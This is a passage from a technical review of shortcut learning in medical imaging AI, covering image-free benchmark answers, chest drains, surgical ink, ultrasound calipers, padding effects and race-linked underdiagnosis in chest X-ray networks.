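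They also selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians said nobody could answer without the image. Many of these consisted of little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Guessing among the five options would be right 20% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models, first with the image and then without it.

| Model | JAMA | NEJM | 175 questions that need the image |
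|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6 / 82.9 | 80.9 / 67.6 | 66.3 / 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8 / 74.9 | 80.0 / 65.0 | 67.4 / 37.1 |
| o3 | 84.8 / 82.7 | 80.9 / 67.0 | 61.7 / 37.7 |
| o4-mini | 80.5 / 78.4 | 75.9 / 66.5 | 58.9 / 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 / 68.9 | 66.9 / 37.3 | 46.3 / 3.4 |

The small drop on the JAMA questions is not in itself evidence of a shortcut, because a doctor could also answer without the image if the description of the patient is detailed enough. But a high score on these questions is weak evidence of a model's ability to read medical images. Xie and colleagues similarly found that driving questions could be answered without a picture of the road.

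The last column is more worrying because four models were right about a third of the time or more on questions that should have been unanswerable. GPT-4o scored below chance because it often refused to answer. Refusing is the better response when the image is missing, but the scoring penalises it.

Gu and colleagues changed the answer options to find the source of the extra correct answers. Shuffling the options lowered GPT-5's score without images from 37.7% to 32.0%, so their order explains at most a small part. Replacing the four wrong options with answers from unrelated questions lowered the score to 20.0%, exactly chance. The original wrong options may have hinted at the answer, because question writers usually pick wrong answers that resemble the right one, which makes the option with the most in common with the others a good guess. Gu and colleagues suggest that the models' training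 data may also have included the questions, taken from the web. But a model that had only memorised the right answer should still have picked it from a set of unrelated options, so any memory must have depended on the original set.

With the image present, the same replacement raised GPT-5's score from 66.3% to 90.9%. The model evidently used information from the images, at least enough to rule out unrelated diagnoses.

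In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 NEJM questions instead of removing them. Each new image made a previously wrong option correct, and the text was unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, while GPT-4o's rose from 36.7% to 41.7%.

Gu and colleagues interpret the falls as a sign that the models rely on learned pairings of images and answers. The evidence for this is limited because, as they acknowledge, the new images may have been harder to read. GPT-5 also chose the new correct answer about half the time, so it did not ignore the change. The published scores do not show how often a model's wrong answer was the old answer rather than a third option. Many old answers would suggest that the model relied more on the text or memory than on the image, while errors spread over the other options would suggest that it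 had trouble reading the image.

Researchers can also edit an X-ray instead of replacing it. *RoentMod* describes a system that adds signs of a chosen disease to a normal chest X-ray. When its developers ran existing X-ray models on the original and edited images, adding one disease also raised the predicted probability of others. The models may have learned that these diseases tend to occur together, as a detector can learn that surfboards tend to appear with people. However, some diseases look alike on an X-ray, and the editing system may also have added signs of a second disease. A radiologist would have to check the edited images before anyone could attribute the effect to the models.

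## Networks that follow marks left by clinicians

Clinicians leave some traces in medical images because they think the patient is ill, whereas a hospital's equipment leaves traces whether or not the patient is ill. A doctor puts a tube into the chest of someone with a collapsed lung, a dermatologist draws on the skin beside a suspicious mole, and a sonographer places measuring marks on the image of an organ. These traces reveal part of what the clinician already knows or suspects about the diagnosis.

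A mark left by a clinician helps a network predict the label because the label usually comes from the same clinicians' records. The mark stops helping when the network assesses a patient whom nobody has examined or treated yet, which is often its intended use. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2023), in *"Shortcuts" Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of X-rays from intensive care, where a network may use chest tubes and the marker for a portable X-ray machine instead of signs of disease.

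### Collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain

In a pneumothorax, air gets between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung partly or wholly collapses. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues compared how well a network detected pneumothorax in X-rays with and without a drain. The network was a DenseNet-121 trained on the NIH chest X-rays, a dataset Zech and colleagues had also used in their pneumonia study.

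A radiologist reviewing the network's false alarms and misses noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. Oakden-Rayner, who is a radiologist, then recorded which test images showed a drain. Drains appeared in 80% of the images with pneumothorax. The network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain, 0.77 for cases without one and 0.87 overall. At a threshold that correctly cleared half of the images without pneumothorax, the network missed 1% of the cases with a drain and 15% of those without one.

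When the network reported a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time in images with a drain and 60% of the time in the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence, because pneumothorax is presumably more common among patients with drains, which alone would make more of the reports correct. The three published AUCs probably do not all come from the same comparison. If both groups of cases were compared with the same negative images, the overall AUC would be the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, which differs from the published value.

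Something other than the drain could also explain the gap between the groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge that small, untreated pneumothoraces are subtle and that radiologists often miss them, so a network might do worse on them even if it ignored drains. But treatment also makes a pneumothorax harder to see, because it shrinks the pocket of air. A drained lung can look almost normal while the image keeps its positive label, and the drain may then be the best available evidence for that label. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) mentions positive labels on images taken after treatment as a known problem in public chest X-ray data.

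Later evidence points more directly to the drain. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that a network was more confident of pneumothorax when an image showed a drain, both in the NIH collection and in CheXpert, another large public dataset. This was true for men and women and, in CheXpert, for images with and without a pneumothorax label. The NIH collection had no drain labels for images without a pneumothorax label. Those images are the most important evidence, because the subtlety of untreated cases cannot explain why a drain would raise the score of a lung that has not collapsed. However, the comparison is still between different patients, and some of those without the label may have had a small pneumothorax that it missed. A more direct test would be to erase the drain and leave the lung unchanged, as Shetty and colleagues erased cars from street scenes.

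### How an average hides the failure

Suppose 80% of pneumothorax cases have a drain, and a network finds 90% of the cases with a drain and 40% of those without. Out of 1,000 cases, it finds 720 of the 800 with a drain and 80 of the 200 without, so its overall sensitivity (the share of true cases it finds) is 80%. But doctors already know about the 800 patients with drains. The network is supposed to find the 200 untreated patients, and it misses 120 of them. A network that found 75% of cases in both groups would have a lower overall sensitivity but would miss only 50 of the untreated patients.

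Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification. A class such as "pneumothorax" contains distinct subsets that nobody has labelled, and good performance on a large subset hides poor performance on a small one. A network may perform poorly on a subset because it relies on a shortcut, or because the subset is rare, has inaccurate labels or shows only subtle signs. For example, a network for detecting hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of all fractures in the test set, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

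An experiment with everyday pictures showed how rarity in the training data affects accuracy. When researchers discarded three quarters of the dolphins from the training images, a network's accuracy on marine mammals fell by 4 percentage points and its accuracy on dolphins fell by 14. The figure for marine mammals as a whole therefore understated the loss on dolphins.

Experts can list and label such subsets in advance, but this takes a lot of work and misses any subset they do not think of. They can also search the network's errors for a pattern, as the radiologist did with the drains, although a rare subset may produce too few errors to notice. Alternatively, a computer can group the test images by the network's internal features and flag any group with many errors. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this on pneumothorax cases, 17% of the images in the high-error group had a drain,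 compared with 84% in the low-error group.

The same method worked poorly on X-rays of bones, where metal implants appeared in 29% of one group and 26% of the other. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a general reason why grouping may fail. Training tends to make a network discard differences between images that don't help it predict the label, so a subset that differs only in one of these ways may not stand out in the network's features. Drains may have been easy to find because they helped the network predict the label.

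A later study, *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues, 2021), tested a commercial network that can detect up to 124 findings on chest X-rays. Its AUC for simple pneumothorax was 0.981. It performed about as well in every subgroup the researchers examined, including those defined by the presence of a drain, with no clinically significant difference, which they defined as a difference in AUC of more than 0.05. Training on many separate findings may have helped, because a network that has to report tubes and collapsed lungs separately makes errors if it treats one as the other. The result shows that a network can detect pneumothorax without depending on drains, but a hospital would still have to test any other network it planned to buy.

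In 2020, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues argued that regulators should not certify a medical imaging model without careful testing for hidden stratification. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* likewise calls for separate results on each relevant subset, and notes that this requires test data that record which images belong to each subset. The original labels in the NIH collection recorded the disease but not the drain, so nobody could have made the comparison without extra work by a radiologist.

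### Surgical ink and rulers

Researchers can test the effect of ink more cleanly than the effect of a drain because they can mark anyone's skin. For *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler, Fink and colleagues photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas before and after marking the skin with gentian violet, a dye that surgeons use. They took the pictures through a dermatoscope, an instrument that magnifies the skin and makes its deeper layers visible. They made a third set by cropping the ink out of the marked pictures. The network they tested was approved as a medical device in Europe and had been trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images.

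| Images | Melanomas detected (sensitivity) | Harmless moles cleared (specificity) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The ink raised the number of false alarms among the 107 benign moles from 17 to 58. Since the moles were the same in both sets, differences between patients cannot explain the increase. The effect on melanomas is harder to judge, because there were only 23 and the network detected 22 of them without ink.

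The AUC fell much less than the specificity because it depends only on how the network ranks the images. If ink raises every score by a similar amount, the ranking hardly changes, but many harmless moles cross the threshold for an alarm. A clinic would use the network with a fixed threshold, so the fall in specificity better reflects what its patients would experience. The AUC could drop further if only some moles had ink, since an inked harmless mole might then outrank an unmarked melanoma.

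Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink may have been more common around melanomas in the training images, which is plausible because doctors mark lesions that they intend to remove. Heat maps also linked the ink to the false alarms. But the cropped pictures produced only 3 false alarms, compared with 17 for pictures that had never contained ink, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink. It may have cut out other misleading features of the surrounding skin or made the mole larger in the frame. The best estimate of the ink's effect therefore comes from comparing the marked pictures with the unmarked ones, not with the cropped ones.

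Whether a network can use ink as a cue also depends on what it has to predict. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a network for telling early melanomas from invasive ones. The researchers kept pictures with surgical marks because every lesion needed removal, so ink could not separate harmless moles from melanomas. They acknowledged a theoretical risk that doctors outline thick melanomas more often, in which case the network could still partly rely on ink.

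A ruler can provide the same kind of cue, since clinicians are more likely to measure a lesion that worries them. Direct evidence for this is more limited than for ink. Winkler, Kommoss and colleagues tested scale bars, the ruler markings in dermoscopic images, in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*. They digitally added bars from different manufacturers to pictures of 130 lesions and ran a commercial network on the versions with and without them. Only the bars differed between versions, whereas the ink experiment required a second photograph.

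### An audit of five skin-lesion classifiers

Researchers have to suspect that ink or a ruler affects a classifier before they test for it. DeGrave and colleagues instead looked for influential features without choosing them in advance. They audited five classifiers of skin lesions: DeepDerm, ModelDerm, the smartphone apps Scanoma and SSCD, and SIIM-ISIC, which closely follows the winning entry in a 2020 competition.

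For each classifier, the researchers trained generative networks to produce two versions of a photograph, one that the classifier would label benign and one that it would label malignant. Both versions had to look realistic and stay close to the original. They also modified an existing training method so that the generative networks would change only features that affected the classifier's output. The CycleGAN in their COVID-19 study did not have this restriction.

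Two dermatologists then examined the pairs in random order without knowing which version was which. They chose the version more likely to be a melanoma and listed how the two differed. Across thousands of images, the most common difference was how dark the lesion was. The classifiers generally rated darker lesions as more malignant, as dermatologists do. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which were not in its training data. Some classifiers also responded to other signs dermatologists use, including irregular networks of pigment, several colours in one lesion and a blue-white veil.

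Other differences, including hair, brown spots and a pink tint, were in the surrounding skin or affected the whole picture. Some of these features may be medically relevant. Brown spots can reflect sun damage, a risk factor for melanoma, although no established guideline uses them for diagnosis. Hair can indicate which part of the body the picture shows. But brown spots made some classifiers more likely to predict melanoma and others less likely, and a genuine sign of risk should make all of them more likely to predict it.

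DeGrave and colleagues tested the effect of the pink tint by shifting the colours of 20,260 real images and running the classifiers again. Making an image pinker moved DeepDerm's prediction towards "benign" and Scanoma's towards "malignant", which matched the results from the generated pictures. Lighting or camera settings could therefore change the prediction for the same lesion. A heat map would probably not have revealed this, because a tint covers the entire picture.

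The audit does not establish how much each feature influenced the predictions. How often the dermatologists noted a difference depends partly on how noticeable and how common it is. The generative networks may also rarely alter large shapes, such as the size of a lesion. The audit provides little information about uncommon features such as sutures, so it could miss a rare clinical mark that an experiment like the one with ink would reveal.

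Scanoma agreed most closely with dermatologists on which picture looked more malignant, but other classifiers detected melanoma better, so agreement with dermatologists was not a reliable guide to accuracy. None of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on the only test set known not to overlap with any of their training data.

### Calipers in ultrasound images

A segmentation network may fail to outline an organ if a mark it relies on is missing. Segmentation might seem less prone to shortcuts than classification, because a classifier can give the right answer after seeing only a mark, while a segmentation network has to trace an outline. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* that this reasoning considers only false positives, so it overlooks this kind of failure.

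They tested this on ultrasound images from the third trimester of pregnancy. During an examination, the sonographer freezes the picture, types a label and places calipers, small marks at the two ends of the distance being measured. The text and calipers differ between views such as the head and the femur, so they indicate which structure is in the picture. Calipers also tend to lie on or near the structure's edge. But a network that outlines organs during a live scan has to work before these marks exist.

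Lin and colleagues trained a network on part of a set of 3,775 images and tested it on held-back images, both with the marks and with the marks removed by in-painting. They graded the masks by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two areas. The two boxes in the earlier IoU example each covered 100 pixels and overlapped by 50, so their Dice coefficient is 2 × 50 ÷ 200 = 0.5, compared with an IoU of 0.33. The table gives Dice as a percentage.

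| View | Accuracy with marks | Accuracy without marks | Agreement before and after marking | Same, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal head | 77.0 | 70.9 | 89.1 | 98.4 |
| Fetal abdomen | 82.1 | 78.9 | 94.8 | 98.5 |
| Fetal femur | 93.8 | 91.8 | 91.5 | 95.4 |
| Maternal cervix | 76.3 | 71.8 | 82.4 | 97.0 |

Accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points without the marks. In-painting might have caused some of this drop by damaging the edges of the organs. Lin and colleagues avoided that problem in their next experiment by running the network on 110 video recordings of sonographers adding marks to a frozen picture. The picture underneath stayed the same, so a network that ignored the marks would have drawn the same mask before and after. The third column of figures gives the overlap between the two masks, which was lowest for the cervix.

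The fix was to train the network on images with the marks removed by in-painting. Its masks then changed much less as the sonographer added marks. Lin and colleagues describe the retrained network as both better and more stable, but agreement between two masks is evidence only of stability, because a network that drew the same wrong mask both times would score 100.

### Zero padding and centred targets

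Clinicians also leave a trace when they center the lesion in the picture, and the people who assemble datasets often crop images around it. A segmentation network can then do well by labelling everything near the edge as background.

Zero padding gives a convolutional network information about position, which in principle it would otherwise lack because it applies the same arithmetic everywhere. Designers surround each layer's input with zeros so that the output is the same size. Suppose a unit adds up three neighbouring pixels in a row. On even skin with a brightness of 5, the sum is 15. At the last pixel in the row, one neighbour is a zero from the padding, so the sum is 10. Later layers spread this difference inwards, giving pixels in a band around the border recognisable features. If nearly all of those pixels are background in the training images, the network learns to treat the features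 as evidence of background.

Lin and colleagues tested this with the ISIC 2017 collection of skin lesions and U-Net, a widely used segmentation network. They cut each image into quarters and kept one at random, so many lesions lay at the border. A network trained on the original images did worse the farther a region was from the centre, and labelled hardly any pixels at the border as lesion. A network trained on the quarters did about as well near the border as in the centre.

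The experiment is good evidence that training on centred lesions harms performance near the edge, but it does not isolate the effect of zero padding, because both networks used it. The lesions in the quarters were also larger and often cut off, and only the second network had seen such lesions in training. Changing the padding while keeping the training images the same would test the mechanism better. Lin and colleagues suggest padding with reflected or repeated pixels as another fix, but they expect it only to weaken the shortcut, because such borders also have distinctive features.

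Lin and colleagues prefer random cropping during training, which breaks the link between position and label. The method is simple, but fewer than 15% of papers on skin-lesion segmentation since 2014 had used it. Transformers that process an image in patches do not need zero padding, but they receive information about each patch's position and might learn the same rule from that. The researchers leave this question open.

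### Whether cropping or avoiding marks is enough

Keeping marks out of the pictures would prevent most of the errors caused by ink. A dermatologist can take the photograph before marking the skin, or crop it afterwards if the ink does not touch the lesion. The same measures work for a ruler at the edge of the frame. Both depend on staff remembering them every time, and a single inked picture can still produce a false alarm.

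Avoiding marks does not help a network detect an untreated pneumothorax, because the network fails when the chest drain is absent. Cropping out the drain would not help much either, since the tube often crosses the lung, which must stay in the image. Developers would have to train the network on more untreated cases, check the labels on images taken after treatment, and report its sensitivity for patients without drains. Erasing drains from the training images would remove the cue but could leave normal-looking lungs labeled positive.

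Calipers cause the same kind of failure, since live scans have none, but they are easier to remove from training images because they are small and the organ's outline does not depend on them. Cropping them out would also remove part of the organ. Cropping tightly around each lesion to remove ink can worsen the problem of centred lesions if the pictures are then used to train a segmentation network, because it centres the lesions more consistently. Cropping also does not remove a colour tint, so a skin classifier that responds to the tint would need training images with more varied lighting and camera settings.

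## Race and sex in medical images and unequal diagnostic errors

Networks can predict a patient's race and sex from medical images, and staff cannot keep this information out of an X-ray as they can keep ink out of a photograph. Some diagnostic networks also miss disease more often in some groups of patients than in others. Many researchers have suspected that this happens because the networks use race or sex as a shortcut. Testing this requires evidence about what a network does with the information, which is much harder to get than evidence that the information is present.

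### Predicting race from X-rays and scans

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard convolutional networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They treat race as a social, political and legal construct, and note that radiologists generally believe they cannot recognise it in an image. For chest X-rays, the networks had to distinguish Asian, Black and White patients in three large collections: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, and a private collection from Emory University. For other images, they had to distinguish only Black and White patients. The table gives the AUC for recognising Black patients.

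| Images | New images from the same source | External test |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Neck X-rays | 0.91 | not tested |
| Mammograms | 0.81 | not tested |

The networks did almost as well on chest X-rays from other hospitals, unlike the COVID-19 detectors that DeGrave and colleagues tested. A cue found at only one hospital could not explain this result.

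Gichoya and colleagues tried to predict race from the suspected explanations alone, without images. Body-mass index gave an AUC of 0.55, disease labels gave at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body size together gave 0.65. The image networks also still recognised race among patients of similar body-mass index (0.92 to 0.99) and in X-rays with no recorded disease (0.95 for Black patients). None of these factors is enough to explain how well the networks recognised race. However, when the training data had an equal distribution of diseases, the networks' AUC was only 0.75. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so the drop may reflect a smaller training set, but it may also mean that disease contributes more than the labels alone suggest.

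Image resolution does not explain the result either. The AUC stayed above 0.95 for images of 160 by 160 pixels and was still better than chance at 4 by 4, where an X-ray consists of 16 brightness values. The networks also did well when a filter removed everything except fine detail, even though the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the pictures were X-rays. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), a preprint of the study, divided each chest X-ray into nine parts. Blanking any one part left the AUC for White patients at 0.90 or 0.91. Training on a single part gave an AUC between 0.60 and 0.88. The information is spread over the whole image and partly repeated, so cropping would not remove it.

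### Scanner settings and other confounders

Technicians might X-ray patients of different races with different machines, positions or exposure settings, which could help networks predict race. Gichoya and colleagues argue that this cannot be the whole explanation, because networks trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital location could also predict race. They add that in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, all patients were X-rayed in the same places by the same processes, "presumably" regardless of race, though the preprint had stated this without the "presumably".

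The caution is reasonable because the wards and the emergency department at Mount Sinai used different X-ray machines. Exposure can also vary on a single machine. Gichoya and colleagues found that a network recognised race less well in photographs of X-rays than in the original files, so part of the signal may depend on how the image was made. However, photographing an X-ray also loses detail. A better test would compare Black and White patients imaged with the same machine, position and exposure settings, or change those settings in copies of one image and check whether the prediction changes.

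For ultrasound videos of the heart, confounders explain much more. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained networks on videos from Stanford and tested them at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. The AUC was 0.85 for sex but only 0.63 to 0.71 for race. They then varied how closely race and sex were correlated in the data. When men and women were equally common among White and other patients, the AUC for race was 0.57. As the data approached all White patients being men and all others being women, the AUC for race approached 0.84, about the same as for sex. Correlating race with age in the same way raised it to about 0.85.

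A network can therefore appear to recognise race when it is detecting something else that differs between racial groups in a particular dataset. This explanation is less convincing for chest X-rays, where age, sex, disease and body size together predicted race with an AUC of only 0.65. Many small differences, including unrecorded ones, could still add up to a strong signal.

### Sick patients whom networks call healthy

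Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, measured how often networks call sick patients healthy. They trained DenseNet-121 on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH chest X-rays and all three combined. In these collections, the label "no finding" means that an image shows none of the listed diseases. The underdiagnosis rate for a group s is

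FPR(s) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s, Y = 0)

Here Y is 1 if the true label is "no finding" and 0 if the patient has a disease, and Ŷ is the network's prediction. FPR is the false-positive rate, where "positive" means "no finding" rather than disease. If 200 patients in a group have a disease and the network outputs "no finding" for 50 of them, the underdiagnosis rate is 25%.

In MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups. For example, it was higher for Hispanic women than for White women. Only MIMIC-CXR had data on race and insurance, and only for patients admitted to intensive care. In the NIH collection, the rate was highest for men and people over 80, although the test set had few images of people that old.

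Groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis, meaning that the networks less often reported disease in healthy members of those groups. The networks were therefore more likely to report no disease in members of these groups, whether sick or healthy, rather than simply being less accurate for them.

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) repeated the analysis with the same type of network on Asian, Black and White patients. They set one threshold for everyone, at which 20% of all sick patients received a false all-clear. They also resampled the test images to balance the racial groups in size, age and rate of disease. The table gives the underdiagnosis rates before and after resampling.

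| Test images | White | Asian | Black | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, original | 20% | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| CheXpert, resampled | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| MIMIC-CXR, original | 19% | 17% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| MIMIC-CXR, resampled | 20% | 19% | 21% | 21% | 19% |

On the original MIMIC-CXR images, the network misclassified 25% of sick Black patients as healthy, compared with 19% of sick White patients. It also correctly classified a larger share of healthy Black patients (80%) than of healthy White patients (75%).

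Newer systems also miss disease more often in some groups than in others. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reports that a model's underdiagnosis rates on MIMIC-CXR differed by around 20% between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

### From encoding race to using it

The argument that diagnostic networks use race as a shortcut has three steps:

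1. A network trained to diagnose disease encodes race, meaning that its internal features contain information about it.
2. The network's error rates differ between racial groups.
3. Therefore, the network uses race in its diagnoses, and this causes the difference.

There is good evidence for the first step. In the preprint, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues trained a network to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR, then trained a probe to predict race from the network's features. The probe's AUC was 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.80 for Asian patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues' results support the second step. Gichoya and colleagues did not measure new disparities, but they come close to the conclusion when they write that AI models "appear to make use of this capability to produce different health outcomes".

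A network can encode something without using it, so the conclusion does not follow. Suppose a network has two internal features, x₁ and x₂, which vary independently and by the same amount. Its diagnostic score is x₁ + x₂, and a patient's group depends on x₁ − x₂. A probe can recover the group perfectly by subtracting x₂ from x₁. But the diagnostic score is unrelated to the group, because a high x₁ + x₂ is equally likely whether x₁ or x₂ is larger. Glocker and colleagues make this point with an example of coloured shapes. They conclude that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a network uses an attribute, however high the probe's score. The vision-language models that Zou and Marttinen probed for depth are a practical example.

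Evidence that one network encodes more about sex and race than another has the same limitation. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023) found that a large pretrained network's features differed more between sexes and races than those of a network trained on CheXpert. Larger differences make a shortcut based on sex or race easier to learn, but they don't show that the network uses one.

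Glocker and colleagues also trained networks to predict disease, race and sex together. If race were useful for diagnosis, strengthening the network's information about it might improve the AUCs, but they hardly changed. The gap in underdiagnosis between Black and White patients grew from 6 to 9 points on MIMIC-CXR and shrank from 3 to 2 on CheXpert. A 5-point gap between women and men also appeared on CheXpert, where there had been none. Encoding race and sex more strongly can therefore affect errors, though not in a consistent direction.

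### Different patients in the test images

Error rates can also differ between groups even if a network makes no use of race. In an invented example, a network misses 10% of obvious diseases and 40% of subtle ones in patients of any race. If 30% of sick patients in one group have a subtle disease, the network misses 19% of that group (0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40%). If 50% of sick patients in another group do, it misses 25%. The 19% and 25% match the rates for White and Black patients, respectively, in MIMIC-CXR.

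The mix of diseases differs between White and Black patients in Glocker and colleagues' test images. Their counts imply that 38% of White patients' images with a disease label show a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), compared with 26% of Black patients' images. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that effusions were less common among the patients their networks missed than among sick patients in general, so effusions seem relatively easy to detect. A group with fewer effusions would then have a higher underdiagnosis rate even if race had no effect on the network's output.

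Resampling supports this explanation. It reduced the gap between Black and White patients from 6 points to 1 on MIMIC-CXR and from 3 to 0 on CheXpert, without any change to the network. If race itself had made the network more likely to output "no finding", most of the gap should have remained.

For effusions, most of the gap remained. On the original MIMIC-CXR images, the network missed 21% of effusions in Black patients and 16% in White patients. After resampling, it missed 20% and 15%. The network also raised fewer false alarms in Black patients. A race shortcut would produce both effects, because effusions were less common in Black patients in the training data. But smaller effusions in Black patients, or differences in how radiologists recorded them, could also explain the misses.

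In another experiment, Glocker and colleagues tested each network on the collection that had trained the other. The gaps hardly changed, and they suggest that the gaps came from the test images rather than the networks. This is weaker evidence than the resampling, because both networks could have learned the same shortcut. In both collections, Black patients had "no finding" more often than White patients and effusions less often.

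Even if the mix of patients fully explained a gap in underdiagnosis between groups, the sick people whose disease was missed would still go without treatment. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that underdiagnosis rates should be equal across groups even when disease rates differ.

### Removing race from a network's features

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested whether classifiers depend on information about race. They ran 230,697 images from MIMIC-CXR through six pretrained networks and trained simple classifiers on the features to detect ten findings, such as effusion or an enlarged heart. They then used linear regression to estimate the part of the features that an attribute such as race could predict, subtracted it, and retrained the classifiers. They measured how much the classifiers depended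 on the attribute by the drop in AUC.

| Attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | Average drop in AUC after its removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The features contained more information about sex and race than about heart failure, but removing the information about heart failure had more than ten times the effect of removing the information about race. How strongly the features encoded something therefore did not show how much the networks depended on it. AUCs differed between racial groups by an average of 0.069. Strong dependence on race did not mean a large gap, since DINOv2, one of the two networks that depended most on race, had the smallest.

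The original classifiers may still have used race, even though the drop was small. Kim and colleagues trained new classifiers after removing the information, so the result shows that classifiers can do nearly as well without it. Their method also removed only what a linear formula could predict, and a more flexible network could still recognise race from the remaining features with an AUC of 0.91. A further test with a nonlinear method ranked the attributes in the same order. AUC could also fail to reveal a shortcut that shifts one group's scores across the alarm threshold, as the ink did for harmless moles.

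### Comparing the weights for diagnosis and metadata

*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) describes a way to examine the original diagnostic output directly. A network's final layer multiplies each internal feature by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights determine how each feature affects the diagnosis. The researchers train a probe of the same form on the same features to predict a piece of metadata, such as the scanner. They then compare the two sets of weights, w_A for the diagnosis and w_m for the metadata, by their cosine similarity:

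cos(w_A, w_m) = (w_A · w_m) ÷ (‖w_A‖ × ‖w_m‖)

The result is 1 if the weights point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In the example of x₁ and x₂, the weights are (1, 1) for the diagnosis and (1, −1) for the group. Their product is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so the similarity is 0, which correctly indicates that the diagnosis does not use the group. If the weights for the group were (1, 0.5), the similarity would be 0.95. Before the comparison, the researchers discard directions in which the features barely vary, keeping enough of them to account for 99% of the variation.

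The researchers first applied the method to a network that recognised four standard views in ultrasound images of fetuses. A probe could identify the scanner from the network's features with an AUC of 0.914, but the weights for the views had little similarity to those for the scanners. They then created a shortcut by selecting training images so that each view came mostly from one scanner, for instance 700 images of the femur from one and 150 from each of two others. This made the weights more similar, especially in a network trained to predict the view and the scanner together. The similarity stayed low when every view had 300 images from each scanner.

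Finally, they examined SA-SonoNet, a network that predicts premature birth from ultrasound images of the cervix.

| Metadata | AUC for predicting it | Similarity to the prediction of premature birth |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel spacing | 0.953 | Moderate |
| Cervical length | 0.800 | Moderate |
| Scanner | 0.772 | Weak |
| Birth weight | 0.612 | Strong |

A short cervix is an established sign of risk, so the moderate similarity for cervical length is desirable. SA-SonoNet is expected to use pixel spacing, the physical size each pixel represents, because it receives it as an input. The researchers dismiss the strong result for birth weight because the probe could barely predict it, so the probe's weights mean little. They conclude that the network encodes the scanner but does not rely on it.

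This evidence concerns scanners rather than race, because networks trained directly to predict the mothers' ethnicity from the cervix images did no better than chance. There was therefore no encoded race whose use the method could test. Applying the method to a chest X-ray network would be much more relevant to the argument about underdiagnosis, because race is easy to predict from chest X-rays.

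The method can also miss a connection, because the similarity depends only on the weights and not on how much each feature varies. In the example with weights of (1, 1) and (1, −1), the similarity is 0, but if x₁ has a variance of 4 and x₂ a variance of 1, the diagnostic and group scores have a correlation of (4 − 1) ÷ 5 = 0.6. The researchers acknowledge that a high similarity also does not show whether the network uses the scanner to recognise the view or the view just helps to predict the scanner.

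Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, use attribution maps to rank the image regions that matter to a diagnostic network, a network that predicts sex, and a diagnostic network trained on data balanced by sex. If the first network's ranking resembles the sex predictor's more than the balanced network's does, the first network may be using sex as a shortcut. In tests that included effusions in chest X-rays, the measure varied with how strongly sex and diagnosis were correlated in the training data. But two networks can use the same region for different reasons.

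### Corrections that fail at another hospital

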